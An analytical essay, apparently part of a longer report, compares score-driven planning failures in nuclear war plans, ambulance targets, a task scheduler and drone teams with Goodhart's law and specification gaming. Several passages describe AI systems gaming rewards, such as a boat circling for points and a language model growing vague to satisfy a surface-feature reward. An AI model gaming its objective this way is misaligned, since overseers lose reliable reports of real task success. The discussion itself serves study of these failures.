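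The planners' method of estimating damage also raised the number of weapons, because a damage floor calls for too many weapons when the estimate leaves out some of their effects. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific complained that the estimates should include fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have reduced the number needed. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004) reports that under the plan's criteria a city like Nagasaki needed three 80-kiloton weapons, although one 22-kiloton bomb had devastated Nagasaki.

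Stacking also limits how many targets a small force can cover. The forces ready for immediate launch would have sent 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points. By the massing threshold, if a weapon gets through 60 per cent of the time, sending a second one to the same target is better only when that target is worth more than two and a half times as much as an uncovered one. Many targets on the list may have met that test, since the planners gave priority to Soviet nuclear forces, but a floor requires the extra weapons whether or not a target meets it.

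### What Kistiakowsky reported and how the planners replied

Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the plan in November 1960. *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* concluded that the staff was following its directives and that the plan should go into effect, but recommended reviewing the damage criteria and the computer methods before the next plan. The staff had stressed its objective procedure, which gave each target points for military worth. Kistiakowsky found that so many steps depended on judgement that the points were "of very secondary importance".

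The memorandum also warned that after a surprise attack had destroyed part of the US force, the same inefficient assignment procedure could waste the remaining weapons and produce "evidence" that the country needed more. The inefficiency had no grave consequences while weapons were plentiful.

Rathjens thought that this second effect suited the Air Force. He vaguely recalled that the Pentagon had asked for about 90 per cent destruction, and said that the planners in Omaha treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97. Deterrence hardly depended on the difference, but a high requirement justified more bombers and missiles. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) quotes an interview in which Admiral Roy Johnson, a former deputy director of the planning staff, made a similar accusation. Both men had sided with critics of the Strategic Air Command, but the incentive they describe was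 real. Ukrainian drone units can also gain equipment, but they do so by hitting targets rather than by raising the required level of destruction.

The Joint Chiefs defended the plan to Kennedy partly by arguing that war might begin with an attack on American bases. Their calculations did not include a specific figure for the chance that a base would survive, so the planners assigned weapons from different kinds of bases to the same target. This is a good argument for some of the stacking. A Soviet strike that destroyed a bomber base would probably not also destroy a missile submarine, so using both protects against shared failure, which is what makes extra drones useless under jamming.

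The Joint Chiefs also argued that a country under nuclear attack would need a simple plan, and that carrying out only part of this one would involve "grave risks". General Thomas Power, who headed both the Strategic Air Command and the planning staff, considered the guidance good enough to use again. The Pacific commander's representative on the staff objected that the methods gave the enemy every advantage and underrated American forces. He feared another plan that found a use for every weapon available. The Atlantic commander's representative wanted to hold some weapons in reserve. If a plan gives no value to unused weapons, even a tiny gain justifies sending one.

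The Joint Chiefs also estimated that even a pre-emptive American attack would have severely damaged only 42 per cent of Soviet strategic attack forces, according to Unredacted. Defenders of the requirements could have argued that this left no room to lower them, and critics could have argued that near-certainty about individual targets had not produced much safety overall.

SIOP-62 was only partly an unintended optimum. Eisenhower approved the 75 per cent minimum and let the plan stand, although by Rathjens's account the result visibly upset him. Burr (2018), in *The Creation of SIOP-62*, quotes Rosenberg, who called it both a "technical triumph" and "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the rigid German war plan of 1914. The next version offered more attack options but still required a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to nuclear sites, which again meant several weapons for each aim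 point.

### Ambulances and the eight-minute standard

Until 2017, the main national standard for ambulances in England was to reach 75 per cent of urgent patients within eight minutes. NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), a letter from its medical director, Sir Bruce Keogh, to the health secretary, reports that half of all calls were in the urgent "red" categories. The other half were "green" and had no national target.

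For most red calls, the clock started when staff identified the problem, when they sent a vehicle or after 60 seconds, whichever came first. It stopped when the first responder arrived, even on a motorbike that could not take the patient to hospital. Sending several vehicles therefore improved the chance of meeting the target. If two vehicles each have an independent 60 per cent chance of arriving in time, sending both raises the chance that at least one does from 60 to 84 per cent. Sending the second vehicle to a green patient instead would not improve the measure. The standard therefore encouraged both massing and starvation, although dispatchers also had a duty to green patients and did not simply maximise the measure.

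According to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), services sometimes sent three or even four vehicles to one call, and one in four vehicles across the country turned back before arriving. Some were recalled because the patient's needs became clear only after the first minute, according to Keogh's letter. Some green patients waited six hours or more, and in some areas green response times had doubled in two years. Even so, the services were missing the target. In July 2017 they reached 60.5 per cent of calls in Red 2, the larger red category, within eight minutes, and they had last met the 75 per cent standard in January 2014, according to official statistics from NHS England (2017).

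A shortage of vehicles also contributed to the long waits. *Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017), the University of Sheffield's evaluation of the reform, reports that ambulances lost 606,000 hours in 2016 queueing to hand over patients at hospitals. That is equivalent to having 69 ambulances out of use day and night all year.

### What the ambulance trial found

In the first phase, call handlers in pilot services could take up to three minutes to assess a call before the clock started. Three opening questions identified patients who might be in cardiac arrest, and those patients still got a vehicle at once. The main comparison covered four services that began in October 2015 and four that kept the old rule. Turner and colleagues adjusted the results for season, number of calls and hours lost at hospitals.

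| Measure | Change in pilot services relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Vehicles sent per call, most urgent category (Red 1) | 0.10 fewer |
| Vehicles sent per call, other urgent calls (Red 2) | 0.06 fewer |
| Vehicles sent per call, lower-priority calls (Green 2) | 0.12 fewer |
| Red 2 calls reached within eight minutes | up 6.6 percentage points |
| Median time from call to arrival, Red 1 and Red 2 | no change |
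| Median time from call to arrival, Green 2 | 149 seconds longer |

The 6.6-point gain is less impressive than it looks, because the clock could start up to two minutes later than before and the median wait from the call did not change. Turner and colleagues argue that the gain is real, since the pilot services also sent their vehicles later. Better evidence of a gain is that the time within which vehicles reached 95 per cent of Red 2 patients, counted from the call, fell by almost three minutes.

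The first phase reduced massing, but the median wait for green patients grew, perhaps because dispatchers dealt with urgent calls first while staff were still assessing the green ones.

Applied across England, the reductions would save about 10,200 dispatches a week, or nearly 9 for every 100 calls in these categories. Many of these vehicles would have turned back on the way, so not sending them saves less working time than avoiding a full response. Turner and colleagues warn that a freed vehicle does not necessarily mean an extra response. NHS England nevertheless announced that up to 750,000 more calls a year would get an immediate response. In the same announcement, it estimated that the reform would free an ambulance on up to 14,500 occasions a week, or 754,000 a year, so it seems to have counted every freed vehicle as an immediate response.

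In the second phase, three services tested new call categories. No other service used these categories, so there was nothing to compare the results with, and Turner and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the new model was better or worse, "only that it is different". NHS England stressed that the trials covered more than 14 million calls without a safety incident attributed to them. That is reassuring about safety, but without a comparison group, even that many calls cannot show whether the new model was better.

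The standards proposed for all of England in July 2017 cover every patient:

| Category | Share of calls | Average response | Nine in ten patients reached within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 48% | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 34% | no standard | 120 minutes |
| 4 | 10% | no standard | 180 minutes |

In categories 2 to 4, if a patient needs transport, only the vehicle that provides it stops the clock, so a motorbike no longer counts. The averages also fix a flaw in the old rule, which gave a service that had missed the eight-minute target no credit for arriving at minute nine instead of minute ninety. Categories 3 and 4 have no such average, so one patient in ten can wait any length of time without the service breaching the standard. In *Written evidence (AES0028)* to a House of Lords committee, Wankhade, Murphy and Heath credit the reform with some improvement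 but say that response targets still dominate how the country judges ambulance services.

### A scheduler that keeps choosing blocked tasks

Apache Airflow is free software that companies use to run chains of computing tasks, such as copying data every night and then producing reports. A proposal drafted in December for community review (Apache Airflow, 2025) describes how Airflow's scheduler can leave tasks waiting indefinitely while the machines that could run them are idle.

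In each cycle, the scheduler takes a batch of waiting tasks from a database in order of priority. It then checks whether each task would break a limit, such as the number of tasks that one workflow may run at once. It discards any that would, and picks the same ones again in the next cycle because their priorities have not changed.

Suppose the batch holds 100 tasks, and workflow A has 5,000 high-priority tasks waiting but may run only ten at a time. Workflow B has 50 low-priority tasks and machines free to run them. Every batch consists entirely of A's tasks until fewer than 100 of them are left. If each of A's tasks takes an hour, B waits about 490 hours, or 20 days, for its first task to start, and extra machines would not shorten the wait.

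The fault is in the scheduler's search for a plan, not in the weights, because a plan that ran ten of A's tasks and all of B's would have a higher weighted total than the one it chose. The result looks like the relay that never gets a drone, but the cause is different. A drone planner could fail in the same way as the scheduler if it shortlisted the most valuable targets and only afterwards capped the number of vehicles per target.

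Airflow's developers have considered several repairs:

| Repair | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check one common limit before choosing the batch | More tasks started in large workflows | Other limits still cause starvation |
| Check all limits in one database query | Covers several limits in theory | Up to ten times slower on large tables, and does not solve every case |
| Search the whole list inside the database | 1.7 to 2 times as many tasks started in benchmarks | Separate code for each type of database, hard to test |
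| Change priorities as tasks wait | Works with the present design and can be switched off | Less predictable, and important work may wait longer |

The proposal favours the last repair, a form of ageing, although it reports benchmark gains only for the third. A task's score would be the sum of three terms, each with its own adjustable weight:

- its fixed priority
- (waiting time + running time) / running time
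- 1 / (time left before the deadline − running time)

The second term raises the value of short tasks faster. After a ten-minute wait, a one-minute task has a value of 11 and an hour-long task has a value of 1.17. The long task reaches 11 after ten hours, so it still eventually runs.

Whether this ends the starvation depends on when the waiting time starts. The proposal defines it as the time since the task joined the queue "/ last examined". If A's and B's tasks joined together and take equally long, counting from when they joined raises their scores equally, and A stays ahead. Counting from the last examination lowers the scores of tasks the scheduler has just rejected, which lets B into the batch.

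The deadline term, as written, grows as the spare time shrinks but turns negative once the task can no longer finish on time. A 30-minute task gains the term's full weight with 31 minutes left and loses the same amount with 29 left. This may be right for photographing a convoy that will have left, but it is wrong for an overdue safety check.

The proposal also describes a problem that ageing would not fix. Airflow cannot interrupt a running task. If a task needs ten slots at once and one-slot tasks are always waiting, each slot that becomes free goes to a small task, and ten are never free together. A higher priority does not help unless the scheduler also keeps slots empty. The suggested remedy is to put the large task in a separate pool. Drone teams have the same problem with a strike that needs three vehicles at once, and holding vehicles back for it leaves some idle.

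The new weights would be zero by default, so existing users would see no change. Users who do not know that their tasks are starving would therefore not benefit from the repair until they changed the settings.

### How far the records apply to teams of vehicles

Of these systems, ambulances are the most like a team of drones, because they take time to travel and dispatchers can redirect them on the way. The trial suggests that planners could reduce churning without a switching bonus by learning more about a task before sending anything. A drone planner could give a reconnaissance drone two minutes to identify a target before assigning several strike drones to it.

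The delay is riskier in war, because a missile launcher may drive away while the planner waits. An enemy who knew which signs triggered an immediate launch could also build decoys that showed them, whereas patients do not fake cardiac arrests to draw ambulances away from others. In SIOP-62, the enemy was only an assumption in the planners' calculations.

Airflow's database lists every waiting task, and English ambulance services can use years of records to predict how many people will call on a winter evening. A drone team does not know how many targets it has yet to find, so it cannot calculate the value of searching in the same way.

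Measurement is also much easier for an ambulance service, because it records when each call arrived, when it sent each vehicle and when the first one reached the patient. These records allowed Turner and colleagues to detect a reduction of 0.06 vehicles per call. Militaries could collect similar records in exercises by logging every assignment, recall and request that got no vehicle, and by running the old and new planners side by side.

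## Whether these failures are cases of Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law comes from economics and specification gaming from AI research, but both concern what happens when someone optimises a number that only partly matches a goal. Some failures in drone planning fit these descriptions, while others only look similar and need a different fix.

### From the money supply to drone planners

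In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply. Each picked the measure of money that had seemed to follow national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers in 1976. In an account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern (1997).

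Taken literally, Goodhart's law is about observed regularities, so it fits a planner's weights poorly. If a relay drone is worth 5 points, that is because somebody chose the number. The law fits the planner's probabilities better. A 0.5 chance that a drone destroys its target is an observed regularity, often measured on drones that flew alone, and it can fail when a planner relies on it to send six drones into the same jamming.

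Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term more broadly, for any case in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The six-drone example meets this definition. With hills in the way, the correlation between score and real worth across all 49 plans is 0.83, so the score separates good plans from bad ones fairly well. Among the ten highest-scoring plans, the correlation is about −0.15, so the score doesn't help to choose among the plans a good solver would consider.

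### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways in which the relationship can fail, and note that they often occur together.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, a proxy equals the goal plus random error, so the option with the highest proxy value probably owes some of its lead to a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Suppose a planner estimates the worth of ten equal targets, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the planner will overestimate the best-looking target by 7.7 points. Choosing that target does no harm, since no other target is a better bet.

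The planner can also correct for the error if it knows how reliable its sensors are. Suppose targets are worth 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A poor sensor, with an error of 10 points, rates one target at 40, and a good sensor, with an error of 5, rates another at 35. Pulling each estimate towards the average according to its reliability gives 30 and 32, so the second target is the better choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that such errors are irreducible and that the law should cover things going unexpectedly wrong instead. That seems right for drones, because better estimates can fix noise that a planner can average out or correct, without any change to the score.

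Choosing the option with the highest proxy value becomes harmful when a few errors are very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law. If extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the options with the highest proxy values, a higher score can mean a worse option. Decoys could have a similar effect. Suppose ordinary targets never look worth more than 60 points, and one detection in a hundred is a decoy. Each decoy looks worth 100 points but is worth nothing. With ten detections, the top-rated target is a decoy about 10 per cent of the time. With 200 detections, it is a decoy 87 per cent of the time, so the team's first choice gets worse on average as the number of detections grows.

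**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a proxy that works over the ordinary range fails at extreme values. Massing under a linear score is a clear example. In the six-drone example, the linear score is exact for one drone at target A but about three times too high for six. In Manheim and Garrabrant's general description of this error, someone keeps only the simplest part of a formula because the rest is small in the range they observed, and optimisation then moves to where the rest matters.

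In the causal form of Goodhart's law, acting on a proxy changes its relationship with the goal. For example, if a developer uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills, the windmills themselves may slow the wind. Kopeikin's fixed-distance relay planner had a similar flaw, because video sent over the links it planned overloaded them.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Ukrainian units respond to a reward in the same way when they launch at a tank already under attack, hoping to get the credit. A unit that claims another's hit gains points, but nothing more is destroyed. An enemy who builds decoys also exploits a proxy, but does so without being offered a reward.

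Goodhart also notes that authorities who set a target may overlook manipulation because they often want to show that they met it. Ukraine's government has the same incentive, since it sets the points for drone strikes and publishes the totals.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm had to learn to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to flip the block over instead. In a boat-racing game, designers gave points for hitting green blocks along the course, and the software steered the boat in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly and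 never finishing the race.

The boat's circles look like churning, but they raise its score, whereas a drone that flips between two equal targets gains nothing, even by its own score. The drone that shuttled between search and relay after ageing had raised the relay's weight is a closer match to the boat. The ageing points were an extra reward meant to steer the drone, and it earned them by relaying for one minute in every ten. Krakovna and colleagues point out that extra rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that a vehicle gains nothing from them by going round in a loop.

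They attribute specification gaming to errors in stating the task, not to flaws in the algorithm. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) divides such errors into three types, all of which occur in drone planning:

- A misweighted score includes the right things in the wrong proportions, such as a weight of 3 for a target that the commander insists on striking.
- An ontological error measures the right concept by the wrong quantity, such as counting expected hits when the commander wants targets destroyed.
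- An error of scope measures the right thing over too small a domain. The planner in the MIT experiments, for example, counted search only in areas that an operator had marked.

In that paper's experiments, agents trained on a faulty reward ended up with a lower true reward in five cases. In four, behaviour changed abruptly as the models became more capable.

A strange solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues mention Move 37, a pivotal move by the program AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised human experts. They know of no objective way to separate such moves from loopholes. Similarly, the best opening salvo against unequal threats can look like massing. An informed commander has to judge whether a strange drone plan is a good solution or a loophole.

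### When a score leaves something out

The formal result closest to starvation is a theorem about incomplete objectives in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. These attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another, and each has a lowest possible value. A robot maximises a score that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

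If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the score is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the score. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because an attribute at its minimum does little harm if the person barely cares about it. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss grows without limit. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The loss typically grows this way when further gains in the scored attributes are worth less and less while the omitted attributes keep falling.

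The six drones are shared among the tasks, and a relay uses one of them. If the relay has no weight, the theorem's argument implies that no drone will act as a relay, because any relay drone could raise the score by doing something else. With a weight of 5, the relay counts toward the score and the theorem no longer applies, but the plan still has no relay because a searcher adds 8.

A positive weight keeps a task from being starved only if the competing tasks have diminishing returns. Suppose the first searcher added 8 points, the second 7 and so on. A team of twelve drones would then always include a relay. If every searcher instead added 8 points, no team size would guarantee a relay.

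The relay example departs from the model in two ways. In the model, more of everything is always better, but a relay is worth nothing when all the other drones are at target A. The loss is also limited, because the number of relay drones cannot fall below zero. With six drones, leaving out the relay loses 30 points. The theorem about unlimited loss better describes the time since a drone last searched a sector, which can grow for as long as the mission lasts.

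Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies, one of which is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values so that every gain in the score is a real gain. Requiring at least one relay drone is similar, but somebody has to know about the relay before they can require it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

The other remedy is for the person to revise the score regularly so that it covers the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Operators in the MIT experiments who changed the planner's goals during a mission were using a version of this remedy. Regular revision suits search, where a gap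 opens gradually, better than strikes, which change the situation instantly and cannot be undone.

### Objections to the comparison

The word "gaming" implies an aim, as when a student copies homework knowing that the teacher wanted learning. An assignment solver has no aim. It adds up numbers and returns the plan with the highest total. It breaks no rule, and the plan without a relay was one of 49 that its designers could have listed in advance, whereas nobody had listed "flip the block" as an option for the robot arm. Calling the failure gaming could lead a commander to look for more obedient software when the weights need correcting. It also encourages stories like the one that spread in 2023 about a simulated drone attacking its own operator. That story is not evidence about any planner. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that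 the US Air Force colonel who told it later called it a "thought experiment" that had never been run.

This is a stronger objection to the word "gaming" than to the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming by behaviour and outcome, without mentioning intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) similarly summarises the research on proxies as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens as optimisation gets stronger, and that the gap is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. It makes sense to reserve "gaming" for people, such as crews who claim credit for others' hits, and to call a solver's plan an unintended optimum.

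A second objection is that neglect can be the right decision. Strict priority is the best policy when each minute a task waits does as much harm as the one before, so calling the resulting long waits a Goodhart effect would treat a correct decision as an error. The objection fails if the commander minds one very long wait more than many short ones, because the score then understates the harm of long waits.

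Churning is the hardest pattern to fit under either term. Noise can make a vehicle switch between two equal targets even when every weight is correct. A vehicle can also switch because the score omits a penalty for switching. This second cause resembles the omitted attributes in the theorem, so a score can have correct weights and still be incomplete.

### Two questions that sort the cases

Would a solver that finds higher-scoring plans more reliably produce a result worth less to the commander? Would perfect information fix the failure?

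In the six-drone example, an exact solver returns a plan whose real worth is 87.5. A rough solver that picked at random from the five highest-scoring plans would average 94.75, because one of the five includes the relay. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same effect in machine learning, where a very good algorithm may find an intricate, unwanted solution that a poorer one would miss.

Perfect information would give the planner every fact its formula uses, such as positions, probabilities and whether a jammer is on, but it would not change the formula or its weights. Even with an accurate map, the planner would not assign a vehicle to act as a relay, because the score has no term for what the relay makes possible.

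| Pattern | Would a better solver make it worse? | Would perfect information cure it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear score sends all six drones to A | Yes | No | Wrong formula |
| No drone relays, although hills block the signal | Yes | No | Value missing from the score |
| Extra drones fly into unsuspected jamming | Yes | Yes | Wrong facts |
| Inspections wait behind urgent targets | No, if the score prices delay correctly | No | Too few vehicles |
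| A drone flips between two equal targets | No | Yes | Noise |
| A drone alternates between sectors because switching costs nothing in the score | Yes | No | Cost missing from the score |
| Units join an attack for the credit | Yes, if units get better at earning points | Only in part | Reward for the wrong thing |

Cases with a "yes" and then a "no" fit both Goodhart's law, in its broad sense, and specification gaming. Their score is wrong, and better sensors or more computing power will not fix it. In cases with two yeses, the planner optimises hard on false facts, so better reconnaissance would help. A "no" in the solver column points to noise or a shortage, neither of which is a reason to change the weights.

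In the linear case, a rough solver might send five drones to A and one to B, raising the real worth from 98.4 to 116.9. The gain is much smaller in the jamming case with weights of 100 and 3, where moving one drone from A to B raises the real worth from 70 to 71.4.

Unlike the drone with equal targets, the alternating drone has accurate scores. Suppose each of two sectors has a score that rises by one point at every replan without a visit and resets to zero after a visit. If the score ignores the flight between them, an exact solver switches sectors at every replan, while one that picks at random switches only half the time.

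Perfect information would expose crews who claim others' hits, but it would not give any crew a reason to fly missions that earn no points.

A single drone can show both churning and starvation. If the planner knew when each target would appear, the drone that never reached the bridge would stop making wasted round trips. It would still not take the photograph, because flying through to the bridge makes two targets wait a total of 48 minutes, which loses 9.6 points, and the photograph is worth at most 5. Only the commander can decide whether that starvation is a mistake.

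A test team could answer both questions by replaying a recorded mission with an exact solver and a rough one, and then with corrected data. The commander would still have to judge the resulting plans, because the team can use these questions to find the cause of a failure only after someone has recognised the failure.

Limiting the solver is mainly useful against omissions that nobody has identified. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a very crude proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) recommends a limit on optimisation for general-purpose AI because nobody can find the breaking point in advance. For the six drones, however, an exact solver with a rule linking B and search to the relay reaches 117.5, far above the rough solver's average of 94.75.

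### Planners that interpret goals

A planner that takes orders in ordinary language might infer from an order to strike B that some drone has to hold the radio link. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write code and divide reconnaissance routes among several drones. It also cites proposals to command groups of drones by intent. Among other things, it measures how mission time changes with the number of drones, but a shorter mission does not show that the plan included everything the commander needed.

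Using a language model adds another proxy, because developers train it on some measure of a good answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that heavy optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build that measure, where superficial signs of quality can dominate the score. Such a model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted.

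*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on a reward for surface features of legal reasoning and tested it on 84 held-out examples. The reward rose but correctness did not. The model's answers became longer, contained more citations and jargon, and were persistently non-committal. The paper also proves that refusing to commit is the best policy under any such reward that does not penalize abstaining.

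A drone planner trained on ratings of written plans could go wrong in a similar way, for example by promising to "monitor" a sector without assigning a drone to it. This is a conjecture, because law and drone planning are very different. Developers could reduce the risk by scoring what the vehicles do in simulation, including on missions that require a relay but whose orders do not mention one.
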